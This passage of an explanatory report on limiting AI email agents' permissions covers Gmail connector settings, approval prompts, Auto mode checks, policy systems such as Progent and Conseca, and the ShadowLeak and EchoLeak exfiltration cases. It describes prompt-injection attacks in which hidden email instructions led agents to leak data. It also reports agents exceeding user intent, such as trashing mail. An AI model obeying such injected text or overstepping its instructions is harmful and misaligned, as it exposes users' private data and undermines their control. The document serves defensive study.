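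Anthropic's pages give conflicting descriptions of what the connector does now. One documentation page, which is probably out of date, still calls it read-only and says Claude can't create, send or modify emails. Anthropic's help page *Use Google Workspace connectors* covers sending, replying and forwarding, and Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* guides readers through the settings for these actions. Someone who read only the documentation page would badly underestimate what the connector can do and might never look at the settings.

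This growth shows a weakness of vendor-run filters. The owner of a Wardgate gateway decides when to install a new version, whereas a vendor can add a tool for all its users at once. Google's permissions may not block a new sending tool, because any Gmail scope that allows drafting or archiving also allows sending. A user who consented when a connector could only write drafts may therefore have already granted it Google's permission to send them.

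### Twenty-four tools

The *Gmail* entry in Anthropic's connector directory lists 24 tools. They fall into four groups according to what happens if Claude uses one by mistake.

| Kind of action | Tools | Does clearing an inbox need them? |
|---|---|---|
| Read | `search_threads`, `get_message`, `get_thread`, `list_drafts`, `list_labels`, `list_filters` | Yes, mainly the first three |
| Reversible change | `label_message`, `label_thread`, `unlabel_message`, `unlabel_thread`, `apply_sensitive_message_label`, `apply_sensitive_thread_label`, `create_label`, `delete_label`, `mark_message_spam`, `mark_thread_spam`, `unmark_message_spam`, `trash_message`, `trash_thread`, `create_draft` | Only those that remove labels or trash mail |
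| Outward message | `send_message`, `reply`, `forward` | No |
| Lasting rule | `create_filter` | No |

The list has no tool for permanent deletion. Engadget's *Claude can help manage your email inbox* also notes that Claude can trash or archive mail but can't erase it. Even a user who allows every tool can normally recover what Claude has trashed.

The connector also has no tool for changing messages in bulk. Each call labels or trashes one message or one conversation, so a runaway agent would do damage more slowly than it could with Gmail's own bulk method.

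Some changes in the second group are harder to reverse than others. Recreating a deleted label doesn't put it back on the messages that had it. A message that Claude wrongly marks as spam is at the same risk of permanent deletion as one in the trash, and the user may be less likely to look for it in the spam folder.

The risk of `create_filter` is the easiest to underestimate, because a filter keeps acting on future mail. A filter that Claude creates to trash a shop's newsletters may also trash a receipt from that shop next month. The directory lists no tool for deleting filters, so the user probably has to delete it in Gmail's settings. Few people need an agent to create filters often, so it makes sense to block this tool and create filters by hand.

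The connector has no archive tool, so Claude presumably archives mail by removing the inbox label with `unlabel_message` or `unlabel_thread`. An owner who allows either tool probably also lets Claude remove other labels, such as "Taxes". OneCLI's "Modify message" action has the same problem.

The directory doesn't explain what the two "sensitive label" tools do. If they can add Gmail's trash or spam label, a user who blocks only the tools with "trash" in their names would leave Claude another way to trash mail. Blocking the "sensitive label" tools too is safer.

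### Three settings for each tool

The settings are "Always allow", "Needs approval" and "Block". According to Engadget, tools that only read default to "Always allow", and tools that write or delete default to "Needs approval". The user can change the setting for a whole group or a single tool.

To have Claude clear an inbox, a user could leave the read tools on "Always allow", allow the two tools that remove labels, require approval for the two that trash mail, and block everything else. These settings come very close to letting Claude only read, archive and trash mail. Setting them up takes a few minutes and requires no knowledge of Gmail's interface. OneCLI's free edition offers a similar choice for each tool but requires the user to run a gateway.

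The settings are simple, but each one applies to every use of a tool. `send_message` has the same setting whether the recipient is a colleague or a stranger, whereas Wardgate can let an agent write freely to known recipients and hold messages to anyone else. The three settings also can't impose a limit such as fifty trashed messages an hour.

In a company, the owners of its Claude account decide whether the connector is available and which groups of employees can use it. Each employee then connects their own mail account. According to Anthropic's course for administrators, owners can make a connector read-only by blocking its write and delete tools. The course suggests that most organizations start this way and add write access once a group has shown that it needs it. This is sensible advice for email, where summaries and searches are useful by themselves. Owners also decide whether employees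 can let Claude send mail without asking each time.

Other vendors offer similar controls. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an "Always allow" switch for each function of a connector, and recommends manual approval for functions that change or send data until the user trusts the connector. OpenAI's custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users configure, let users agree or refuse each time or agree permanently, but as of late 2025 they had no permanent refusal. A user who never wants an inbox agent to send mail would therefore have to refuse each time it asks.

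### The token still permits sending

When a user connects Gmail, Google's consent screen lists permission to send email, even if the user intends to block every sending tool. Anthropic acknowledges this on its help page and explains that Claude asks for approval by default. The user's settings change what Claude can do through the connector but don't change the access token, so Google would still accept a request to send mail made with that token.

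The restrictions a user sets in Claude's web and desktop apps may not apply in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Hartherz (2026), in *Claude*, a note for software developers, warns that Claude Code in the terminal doesn't apply them, and that connections to outside services start with full permissions. The note covers connectors in general and dates from July 2026, so Anthropic may have fixed this since. A user who has blocked sending can check by asking Claude Code to send a message to their own address.

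Claude can also operate a web browser, so a webmail login there is another way to bypass the settings. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* includes permanently deleting emails, but not sending them, in its list of actions that Claude must never take in the browser.

A Gmail user can withdraw Claude's underlying permission to send only by disconnecting Claude in their Google account, which also ends its access to read and archive. An Outlook connector could keep that access without being able to send if its vendor didn't request Microsoft's separate permission for sending.

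### What Auto mode changes

Whether a person decides on an action marked "Needs approval" depends on the mode Claude is running in. Claude's browser extension and Cowork, the part of Claude that carries out longer tasks, have three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks the user. Auto mode replaces most of these questions with a check by an AI model, which reviews each action and blocks those it judges unsafe. Skip mode removes the questions without adding a check.

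| Tool's setting | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, usually without a check | Runs |
| Needs approval | The user decides | The automated check decides | Runs |
| Blocked | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Most of the table follows *2.2 Modes and Governance* (2026), a workshop guide written for the company Grupo Salinas. The guide differs from Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* on one cell. According to the guide, Auto mode checks any tool that writes or deletes, even if the user has set it to "Always allow". Anthropic says Auto mode checks such a tool only if the connector marks it as destructive, and Anthropic is more likely to be right. A user who sets `send_message` to "Always allow" because they are tired of prompts may therefore also turn off the automated check that would have replaced the prompts.

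Blocking is the only setting that works the same way in all three modes. A user who never wants Claude to send mail should therefore block the sending tools instead of leaving them on "Needs approval" and planning to refuse each request.

Anthropic made Auto mode the default in Claude Code for most plans in August 2026. In a 22 October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it announced that Auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The automated check could then approve outgoing mail for someone who connected Gmail in August and left every setting alone. Anthropic's help page still says that Claude asks for users' approval by default.

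Anthropic's guide for Team and Enterprise plans describes a switch that lets owners keep Manual mode as the default. Most Enterprise tasks still start in Manual mode. Anthropic recommends this mode when a mistake would be hard to undo, such as when sending messages.

### Do people read approval prompts?

An approval prompt, like Wardgate's hold on messages, gives the user a chance to notice an unfamiliar address and refuse. It needs no complicated rules and also catches honest mistakes, such as a reply to the wrong Alex. But it only works if the user reads it, and the evidence on that is discouraging.

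Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, studied how people decide what an agent can do with their data. They recruited 205 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and discarded two for invalid responses. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools such as email, calendars and banking apps. They could agree or refuse, and either make the answer permanent or have the assistant ask again next time. In five questions, the assistant also requested data that the task didn't need, and every question included a warning that this might happen.

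Only 3% of participants never shared unnecessary data. The figure of about 90% in Help Net Security's *How researchers are teaching AI agents to ask for permission* seems to be the share of participants who overshared in at least 15% of requests. The share who chose "always share" at least once is 83% in one passage of the paper and 95% in another.

Misunderstanding explains some of the oversharing. Participants shared unnecessary data 78% of the time when they wrongly believed the task needed it, but they still agreed to share it about 38% of the time when they had correctly identified it as unnecessary. Better explanations in the prompt would therefore address only part of the problem.

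The study also gives some support for approval prompts. For email tools in work tasks, participants chose to share permanently in 28% of cases, and to share but be asked again in 54%. They also became more careful when the assistant mistakenly requested unnecessary data along with the necessary data. In that condition, 26% never chose "always share", compared with 17% when the assistant requested only necessary data.

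The participants were responding to imaginary scenarios with nothing at stake. People might be more careful with their own mail, or less careful when rushing to finish a real task. The study was also about sharing data rather than approving actions, so it is only indirect evidence about approval prompts for sending email.

Anthropic has published data on prompts in actual use, though for Claude Code rather than Gmail. Users approved 97% of them, up from the 93% reported in an earlier article. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't paying attention. In a more informative experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and, partway through, changed the text of one approval prompt to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17%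 when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more other prompts.

The decline is consistent with frequent prompts training people to click "approve". The overall rate may exaggerate the problem, because the testers worked in a practice environment with none of their own code at stake, and because a shell command is harder to read than a short email. Even so, a user who has approved trashing 400 newsletters one by one is unlikely to notice if the next prompt is to trash a contract.

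Approval prompts seem to work better when they are rare and concern something meaningful. Claude Code sometimes presents a whole plan for approval before starting work, and users reject 39% of those plans, compared with 3% of individual requests. Part of the gap must come from users who dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but it still supports requesting approval for a whole batch of messages at once. The Gmail connector's tools act on one message or conversation at a time, so unless Claude's apps group the requests, "Needs approval" produces individual prompts, which are more tiring.

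### Letting a model approve instead

In the same experiment, Auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that Auto mode allowed, so adding their review to the automated check would have raised the total blocked only to 943. Neither stopped the remaining 110, about one in ten.

The check did less well on real cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that it missed 17% (about nine) of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be quite different. The check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test in which the check missed most of a set of deliberately ambiguous cases.

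Anthropic's evidence from everyday use also favours Auto mode, but it is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in Auto mode. Users chose their own modes, though, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruptions, though it wrote in the earlier article that Auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

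The check's design suggests how it would handle email. It receives the user's messages and Claude's tool calls, but Anthropic removes Claude's explanations and anything the tools return. Because the check never reads the emails, text in a malicious one can't influence its decision. If a user asks Claude to tidy their inbox and Claude tries to forward a message to an unknown address, the check has a good chance of blocking the forward because it doesn't match the task.

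Trashing is harder for the check to judge. If the check for Gmail works as it does in Claude Code, its input shows that the user asked for a tidy inbox and that Claude is trying to trash message `18c2`, but not whether that message is a newsletter or a signed contract. Anthropic found a similar uncertainty in most of the misses it examined, where the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as covering the action. The check could easily treat "Clean up my inbox" as consent for every message that Claude decides to trash.

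Wu and colleagues propose a different kind of automated approval, which predicts what a particular user would choose. Their model learns from the past decisions of that user and similar users. It matched participants' answers 85% of the time, or 67% with no history from the user. This could reduce the number of prompts, but nearly all the people it learns from overshared, so a model that predicted their choices perfectly would overshare too.

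For an email agent, approval prompts are probably most useful for sending. A person who has Claude answer five messages a day can read all five prompts and judge each decision. That is a good reason, in Manual mode, to keep "Needs approval" on the sending tools if the user wants Claude to reply to mail. Engadget suggests relaxing the setting once the user is comfortable with the quality and tone of the replies. But good replies to ordinary mail are very weak evidence of how Claude will handle a malicious message or an ambiguous request. Yue gained the same kind of confidence from weeks of success with a toy inbox.

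## Progent: permissions written for each task

Wardgate, OneCLI and Claude's Gmail connector all apply the same rules to every task, but the same action can be right in one task and wrong in another. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives the example of deleting email, where whether it is appropriate depends on what the message contains, whether the user wants to clear out junk or erase sensitive mail, and whether the account is for work or personal use. An owner with one fixed list has to allow deletion in all of these cases or in none.

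Progent, a research system developed mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, gives the agent new permissions for each task. A language model writes them from the user's request, and ordinary code checks every tool call against them. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) point out in *Progent* that an agent needs the tool for sending mail when the user says "email Alice an update", but that this tool can leak data when the user only wants a summary of unread mail. Progent can let the agent email Alice for the first request and block all sending for the second.

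### Rules, conditions and fallbacks

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule contains:

- an effect, either "allow" or "forbid"
- the name of one tool
- conditions on the tool's arguments, which are the values supplied with a call, such as a recipient or a folder
- a fallback, which determines what happens when Progent blocks a call

Conditions can test whether a value equals another, appears in a list, falls below a number or matches a text pattern. They can also check a list's length and its individual items. The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user what to do, or return an error message. Shi and colleagues mostly use the error message, which gives the reason for the refusal and tells the agent to try something else and continue with the user's task.

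When the agent calls a tool, Progent collects the rules for that tool and checks the "forbid" rules first. If all the conditions of a "forbid" rule hold, it blocks the call. Otherwise, it allows the call only if all the conditions of an "allow" rule hold. An "allow" rule can therefore come before or after a "forbid" rule in the list without changing the result, whereas in Wardgate, swapping two lines can expose a folder of bank mail.

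Priority matters only when there are several policies. A company, a developer and a user can each add a generic policy, which stays the same for every task, and rank these policies. Progent checks the highest-ranked policy first and moves to the next only if that policy neither allows nor forbids the call. If the company forbids permanent deletion, no policy written for a task can allow it. Likewise, if the company lets its agents read all mail, the policy for a task can't limit reading to one folder.

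Progent's conditions also solve a problem with OneCLI, which can check whether a request to change Gmail labels mentions `INBOX` but not whether it changes anything else. In simplified notation, a Progent rule for archiving could look like this:

```
allow modify_message when {
  removeLabelIds.length == 1,
  removeLabelIds[0] == "INBOX",
  addLabelIds.length == 0
}
```

The agent can remove the inbox label and do nothing else. Progent checks decoded values rather than searching the raw text of a request, so an attacker shouldn't be able to hide a label by encoding its name differently.

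*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common frameworks for building agents and found that they control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't check whether each call is authorized.

### Archiving newsletters older than 30 days

Suppose an agent has two invented mail tools. `search_emails` takes a category and a minimum age in days, and `move_email` takes a message ID and a folder. The user says "archive newsletters older than 30 days", and the model writes this policy:

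```
allow search_emails when { category == "newsletters",
                           30 <= older_than_days }
allow move_email    when { folder == "Archive" }
```

The second rule doesn't mention newsletters or 30 days because Progent can only check a call's arguments, and `move_email` receives an ID and a folder, which don't show a message's age or type. At this point, the agent could archive any message in the inbox.

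The agent runs the search, which finds three messages. The model can now replace the second rule with a tighter one:

```
allow move_email when { id in ["18c2", "18d7", "18f0"],
                        folder == "Archive" }
```

If the agent calls `move_email` with the ID `18c2` and the folder "Archive", Progent checks the call against the only rule for that tool. Both of the rule's conditions hold, so Progent passes the call on unchanged. If the agent gives the same ID but the folder "Trash", the condition on the folder fails. Progent then returns an error, and the message stays in the inbox.

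| Call | Under the first policy | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Move newsletter `18c2` to Archive | Allowed | Allowed |
| Move newsletter `18c2` to Trash | Refused | Refused |
| Move receipt `19a4` to Archive | Allowed | Refused |
| Send a message | Refused | Refused |

The receipt is safe only if the search was accurate. If the mail provider had categorized the receipt as a newsletter, its ID would be on the list and the agent could archive it.

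### Changing the policy during a task

The model needs the search results to write the tighter rule, but those results may contain text from an attacker. Progent therefore updates a policy in two steps. After each tool call, the model first decides whether the call might justify a change. It receives the user's request and the call but not the result, so a malicious email can't affect this decision. If it decides that a change may be needed, it receives the result and writes a new policy.

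A malicious email could influence the new policy, so Progent compares it with the old one using an SMT solver, a program that works out whether a logical formula can be true. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. The new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed everything the new one allows. The solver checks this for every possible combination of arguments. If it holds, Progent applies the new policy automatically. If the new policy allows even one call that the old one refused, Progent treats it as an expansion, which requires approval. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one is therefore still an expansion.

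Shi and colleagues call the resulting guarantee monotonic confinement, meaning that the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow between approvals. Christodorescu and colleagues had called for policy languages that let software work out how a new policy changes an agent's overall privileges, and Progent's check does this.

In Shi and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in an email from Alice. The initial policy only allows the agent to find that email. Alice's email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes allowing three more tools and Progent requests approval. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the model narrows the policy to allow Slack messages only to that name. One of the recent emails then tells the agent to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this leads the model to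 add the email-sending tool, the solver detects an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

The guarantee doesn't ensure that the model narrows a policy when it should. In the newsletter example, a malicious message among the search results might cause the model to leave the first `move_email` rule in place. Progent would accept this because an unchanged policy counts as a narrowing. The agent could then still archive any message.

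The guarantee also depends on who approves expansions. The owner can set Progent to refuse them all, accept them all, decide based on the tool involved, or ask a person. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) criticizes Progent because malicious tool results may lead it to loosen its own rules. The paper seems to describe an earlier version. The solver now detects such changes, but this doesn't protect an owner who accepts every expansion.

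### AgentDojo

Researchers usually test systems like Progent on AgentDojo, a suite of simulated tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data that the agent's tools return. Its 97 tasks are divided among banking, Slack, travel, and a "workspace" group with email, calendars and files. Combining the tasks with different attacks gives 629 attacked runs. In a common attack, an attacker inserts a message with an instruction to do something else before the user's task.

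AgentDojo has two main measures. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Task completion, which researchers call utility, is the share of the user's tasks that the agent finishes. Researchers measure it with and without attacks.

Neither measure is useful alone, because an agent that refuses every task is safe from attacks but completes no work. Zhang and colleagues tested a detector that stops the agent whenever it suspects an injection. In the banking tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 37.5% of tasks when it was not under attack, compared with 87.5% without the detector.

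AgentDojo tests attacks, so it doesn't measure how well a system would limit a mistake like the one in Yue's inbox. It also doesn't measure how often the system interrupts the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria for least-privilege systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks.

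### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo and on ASB, a similar benchmark with ten agent scenarios. They used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both to run the agent and to write the policies. The table gives the results from the paper's latest version.

| Benchmark | Who wrote the policy | Attack success without Progent | With Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | A model, which couldn't change it later | 39.9% | 2.5% |
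| AgentDojo | A model, with every expansion accepted | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | A model, with a person reviewing the initial policy and every expansion | 39.9% | 0% |
| ASB | A model, with every expansion accepted | 70.3% | 3.9% |
| ASB | People | 70.3% | 0% |

The 1.0% is more impressive than it looks, because accepting every expansion simulates a very careless user. Progent also kept task completion close to that of the unprotected agent. However, the AgentDojo test used a generic, human-written policy that always allowed harmless reading tools, so the test is weak evidence of how well a model would limit what an agent reads.

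The two results of 0% show what an expert could achieve. For AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues assumed a security-conscious reviewer who would reject any expansion that added a malicious address. On ASB, the people who wrote the rules knew which tools were trustworthy. The model lacked this information, and most of its failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to legitimate ones. Shi and colleagues think a person without that knowledge would also struggle to tell the two apart.

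The choice of model to write the policies made some difference, but attack success stayed below 5% with the other models tested. Some newer agents resist injection fairly well by themselves, but Progent still reduced attack success from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4, and from 4.8% to 0.3% for a version of Llama that Meta had trained to resist injection.

An attacker who knows about Progent might target the model that updates the policy. Shi and colleagues tried three such attacks. The first included an instruction telling the model to allow all tools whenever it updated a policy, the second included a reminder to permit the tools that the attack needed, and the third used an automated program to search for effective injections. Attack success rose only marginally, even though Progent accepted every expansion of the policy.

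The burden on users seems small, as only 6% of policy updates were expansions that would need approval. But Shi and colleagues don't report how much extra time or money Progent requires. Progent consults a model after every tool call to decide whether to update the policy, so an agent that makes 400 calls to clear an inbox would cause at least 400 extra model requests. As a rough guide, Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) found in *MiniScope* that having GPT-5 choose the permissions for tasks involving several apps cost about $0.06 per task and raised the total time from about 5 seconds to 20. Their prompts included long descriptions of every app, so Progent's requests may well be cheaper.

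### Tests by other researchers

The closest thing to an independent replication is *SecureClaw* (2026), which ran Progent's released code on all of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded in 24 of 629 runs (3.8%), which is still a low rate but higher than the 1.0% that Shi and colleagues reported. Without attacks, the agent completed 59 of 97 tasks (61%). The paper also presents a competing system, which completed the same number of tasks and let through 4 attacks. CaMeL, which uses data-flow rules, stopped every attack but completed only 29 tasks.

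*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of relying only on AgentDojo's fixed ones. It tested Progent with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

| Measure | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| Success of fixed attacks | 50.4% | 1.5% |
| Success of generated attacks | 34.7% | 3.6% |
| Tasks completed without an attack | 63.2% | 57.9% |
| Tasks completed during fixed attacks | 40.1% | 31.9% |

These results support Progent's main security claim, but its effect on task completion is less clear. Shi and colleagues found that Progent helped agents complete more tasks during attacks, but in these results it made them complete fewer. *Agent-Sentry* (2026), which also presents a competing system, found a similar trade-off on its own benchmark. Progent scored 97.7% for security but only 69.2% for task completion. The paper attributes the lower score to a structural weakness of lists of allowed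 actions. A model that writes such a list in advance will sometimes leave out a call the task turns out to need.

AgentDojo may also be too easy. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more tasks that require the agent to adapt to what it finds. With every defence it tested, GPT-4o completed far fewer of these tasks than it did without one, and many of the defences blocked attacks mainly because they blocked too much in general.

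A simpler system might provide most of the benefit. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) estimates from recorded runs that a model-written list of allowed tools would by itself reduce attack success from 46% to about 10%. Adding limits on what each tool can access and on the order of calls would reduce it to 2%. Zhang and colleagues found a similar reduction in AgentDojo's workspace tasks, which include email. Having a model choose the tools for each task reduced attack success from 26.7% to 2.9%, but also reduced task completion from 77.5% to 65%.

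Conditions on arguments matter more for clearing an inbox than these averages suggest, because a list of permitted tools can't allow archiving but block trashing if one tool does both.

### Who writes the policy?

The main objection to Progent is that somebody has to write all these rules. Most users can't, as the five OneCLI rules for Gmail suggest, and a model that writes them can make mistakes or be manipulated by an attack.

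Zhu and colleagues tested how well models choose permissions. They gave each model a planned list of calls and a table of which permissions allow which calls, and asked for the smallest set that would allow every call. Commercial models chose that set 70–83% of the time and open models 20–34%. The commercial models usually chose enough permissions for the task, but often too many. Models did worse on tasks involving several apps and on services with overlapping permissions, such as Gmail.

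Progent's solver doesn't catch errors in the initial policy, because it only compares each new policy with the one before. If the model starts by allowing the agent to move any message to any folder, later policies that allow the same will pass the check. The owner can have someone review the initial policy, but the reviewer has to be able to read it.

#### Rules with explanations

Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, is designed to make model-written policies easier to review. The model adds a plain-language explanation to each rule so that the user can approve the rule before the task starts or an expert can check it later. The model receives the user's request and information the developer trusts, such as the user's contacts and file names, but never the text of incoming mail. Ordinary code then enforces the policy, as in Progent.

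In one example, Alice asks her agent to read unread work emails and answer any urgent ones. Conseca forbids deleting mail because the task doesn't involve it. The agent can send mail only from Alice, to addresses that contain "@work.com", and with "urgent" in the subject.

The example also shows how easily a reviewer who reads only the explanation could approve a faulty rule. According to the explanation, the rule limits recipients to users on the list of work addresses. But the printed condition only requires "@work.com" to appear somewhere in the address, so it would also accept `eve@work.com.evil.net`, which could belong to an attacker. Tsai and Bagdasarian acknowledge that Conseca relies on experts to check that explanations and conditions match.

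They tested Conseca on 20 file and email tasks with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

| Policy | Tasks completed, on average | Blocked inappropriate actions? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, allowing everything except deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbidding all changes | 0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The last column is based on an email that asked the agent to forward messages about urgent security problems to an employee. Conseca blocked the forwarding unless the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Neither fixed policy could distinguish between tasks in this way, and Conseca still completed nearly as many tasks as the permissive one. The evidence is promising but weak, because the test used only 20 invented tasks and one malicious email.

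Conseca's model writes the policy without reading the email, so the email can't mislead it. But if a user says "do what my manager's email asks", the model has to write the policy without knowing what the email asks for. Progent can add permissions after the agent reads the email, but it has to ask for approval. According to UMass' *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise*, Google now uses Conseca's design in its platform for business agents to check tool calls against the user's intent and plain-language rules.

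#### Policies learned from results

Zhang and colleagues designed AgentSandbox, which learns its policies by trial and error. One long-term agent keeps the user's personal information and has no direct contact with outside services. For each task, it creates a temporary agent that receives only the information the task needs and disappears afterwards. A policy engine scores the results for privacy and task completion, and uses the scores to improve the rules for sharing information.

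On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, AgentSandbox reduced the average attack success rate from about 44% to 4.3%, while task completion fell only from 83.8% to 82%. (The paper's text gives 58.84% as the attack success rate without a defence, but that figure is the average task completion during attacks.) Zhang and colleagues tested only one kind of attack.

This approach spares users from writing rules, but it is less suited to an agent that clears an inbox. AgentSandbox mainly limits what the temporary agent knows about the user, and a mail-sorting agent has to read the user's mail. AgentSandbox also has to find out about mistakes to learn from them, and a user may not notice a wrongly archived message for months. Its learned policies are instructions to language models, so they don't provide the firm guarantee that Progent does, though AgentSandbox also has a fixed filter for messages to and from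 outside services.

#### Calculating permissions from existing scopes

MiniScope, a system by Zhu and colleagues, calculates which of the providers' published scopes a task requires, so nobody has to write a policy. The agent first submits its planned calls. MiniScope weights each scope by the number of operations it allows, then finds the set with the lowest total weight that covers every planned call. The user can grant these scopes once, for the session or permanently, or refuse them. MiniScope holds the real credentials and blocks any call outside the granted scopes.

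The calculation adds at most a few percent to a task's running time, and no email can influence it directly. It can also expose excessive permissions in existing products. Zhu and colleagues found that ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes covering 50 operations, including modifying and deleting mail, when 32 would have been enough for its advertised read-only features.

Counting operations is a crude measure of risk, since listing labels counts as much as sending mail. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether there is always a single best set of scopes. If two sets score the same, the method doesn't establish which is safer.

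A bigger problem for email is that MiniScope relies on the provider's scopes, which bundle several operations together. Once a user has granted gmail.modify for archiving, MiniScope would let a misled agent send mail too. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that MiniScope doesn't stop attacks that use only the granted scopes. They suggest permissions for individual operations as a possible extension, but worry that users would start approving requests without reading them.

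Their main example shows that bundles can also make it harder to refuse a request. A user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent requests full access so it can both send and delete. If the user refuses, the agent can't delete the email, but it can't send the reply either.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm between 18% and 60% of their requests, depending on how cautious they were, and even 18% could be tiring. A simulated user guided by a language model had to confirm a quarter as often as with a separate permission for each operation.

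#### Approving a purpose

The Clawvisor gateway applies a similar idea to real accounts, including Gmail. According to its developer's blog post, *Introducing Clawvisor* (Levine, 2026), the user approves a purpose instead of a list of actions. The agent declares what it wants to do and why, for example "check today's schedule for a morning briefing". After the user agrees, the agent must give a reason for each request, and a language model checks whether the request fits the purpose. Clawvisor holds the credentials and asks the user to approve any request outside the approved tasks.

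Most people can judge a purpose more easily than a condition on a tool's arguments. The model can also catch problems that a simple list of actions would miss. Levine reports that it blocked an agent that requested ten years of calendar entries for a briefing about one day. When he put an instruction to approve the request into the agent's stated reason, the check flagged it as an injection. These few examples come from the product's developer, who gives no success rates.

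Clawvisor might have helped Yue. If she had approved the purpose "suggest messages to archive or delete", Clawvisor would still have had it after her agent lost her instruction during compaction. Its check would probably have refused the request to trash mail, but a model would have made that decision, so refusal was not guaranteed.

Clawvisor also offers standing tasks, which the user approves once and which never expire, to reduce the number of prompts. How strict the check is then depends on how narrowly the user words the purpose. The model can compare each request with a specific purpose like "archive newsletters older than 30 days", but almost any archiving or trashing would be consistent with "keep my inbox tidy".

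## ShadowLeak: mail stolen through permission to read

An agent can leak mail from an account even if it's only allowed to read it. On 18 September 2025, the security company Radware (2025) announced that a single email could get ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to pass private details from a user's Gmail account to a stranger. Radware named the flaw ShadowLeak. The agent put the details into the address of a web page and then opened the page, without sending any mail.

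### What left the account

OpenAI launched Deep Research in February 2025. The agent searches for information on a topic for 5 to 30 minutes, then writes a report. Users can also connect it to Gmail and other services, so that the report draws on their own mail as well as the web.

Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the technical account of the flaw, describes a test in which the user had given the agent access to Gmail and the web. The inbox contained an ordinary email with an employee's name and home address, and a malicious email with instructions that the user couldn't see. The user asked the agent to research that day's emails about a new employee. The agent read both messages, then requested a page from the attacker's server and included the name and address in the request. It didn't ask for confirmation, and nothing on the screen showed that it had sent the data.

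Radware calls this a zero-click attack because the user never had to open the malicious email. The attack still required the user to start a task that made the agent read the email, so someone who used Deep Research only for web research was not at risk from their inbox.

The model refused the researchers' first attempts, and later ones worked only some of the time. The final version worked every time in repeated tests, though Radware doesn't say how many it ran. Even so, the results show that an early refusal offers little protection, since an attacker can keep rewriting the email until it works.

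Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling Radware, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. Radware's accounts describe a demonstration and don't mention any real victims. That is only weak reassurance, because a real theft would have been hard to notice. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company's own network monitoring wouldn't have recorded it. (Radware was recruiting testers for a product that protects agents, so it had a reason to stress this.)

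A mail gateway wouldn't have helped much. The agent used Gmail only to read messages, which any useful filter would allow, and it sent the harmful request to a website. Deep Research's browser ran on OpenAI's servers, so only OpenAI could have limited its network connections. Radware found no restriction on which addresses the agent could open.

Researchers at Aim Labs found a similar flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can draw on a company's mail and files. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes how one email could make Copilot leak internal data by getting past several defences in turn, including a classifier meant to detect prompt injection. According to Radware, the data left when the user's app displayed content that the attacker controlled, whereas in ShadowLeak it left from the vendor's servers. Aim Labs reported EchoLeak in January 2025, Microsoft finished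 the patch in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not accessed sensitive user data.

Clear public cases of a commercial assistant leaking mail after one message are harder to find for 2026. Willison was still collecting posts about this kind of risk that year, including one on ChatGPT Work, which OpenAI announced on 9 July. But a product can carry the risk even if no one has found a working attack on it. Researchers did reproduce the problem in their own test systems. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) got a group of agents to email job applicants' details to an outsider.

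### The lethal trifecta

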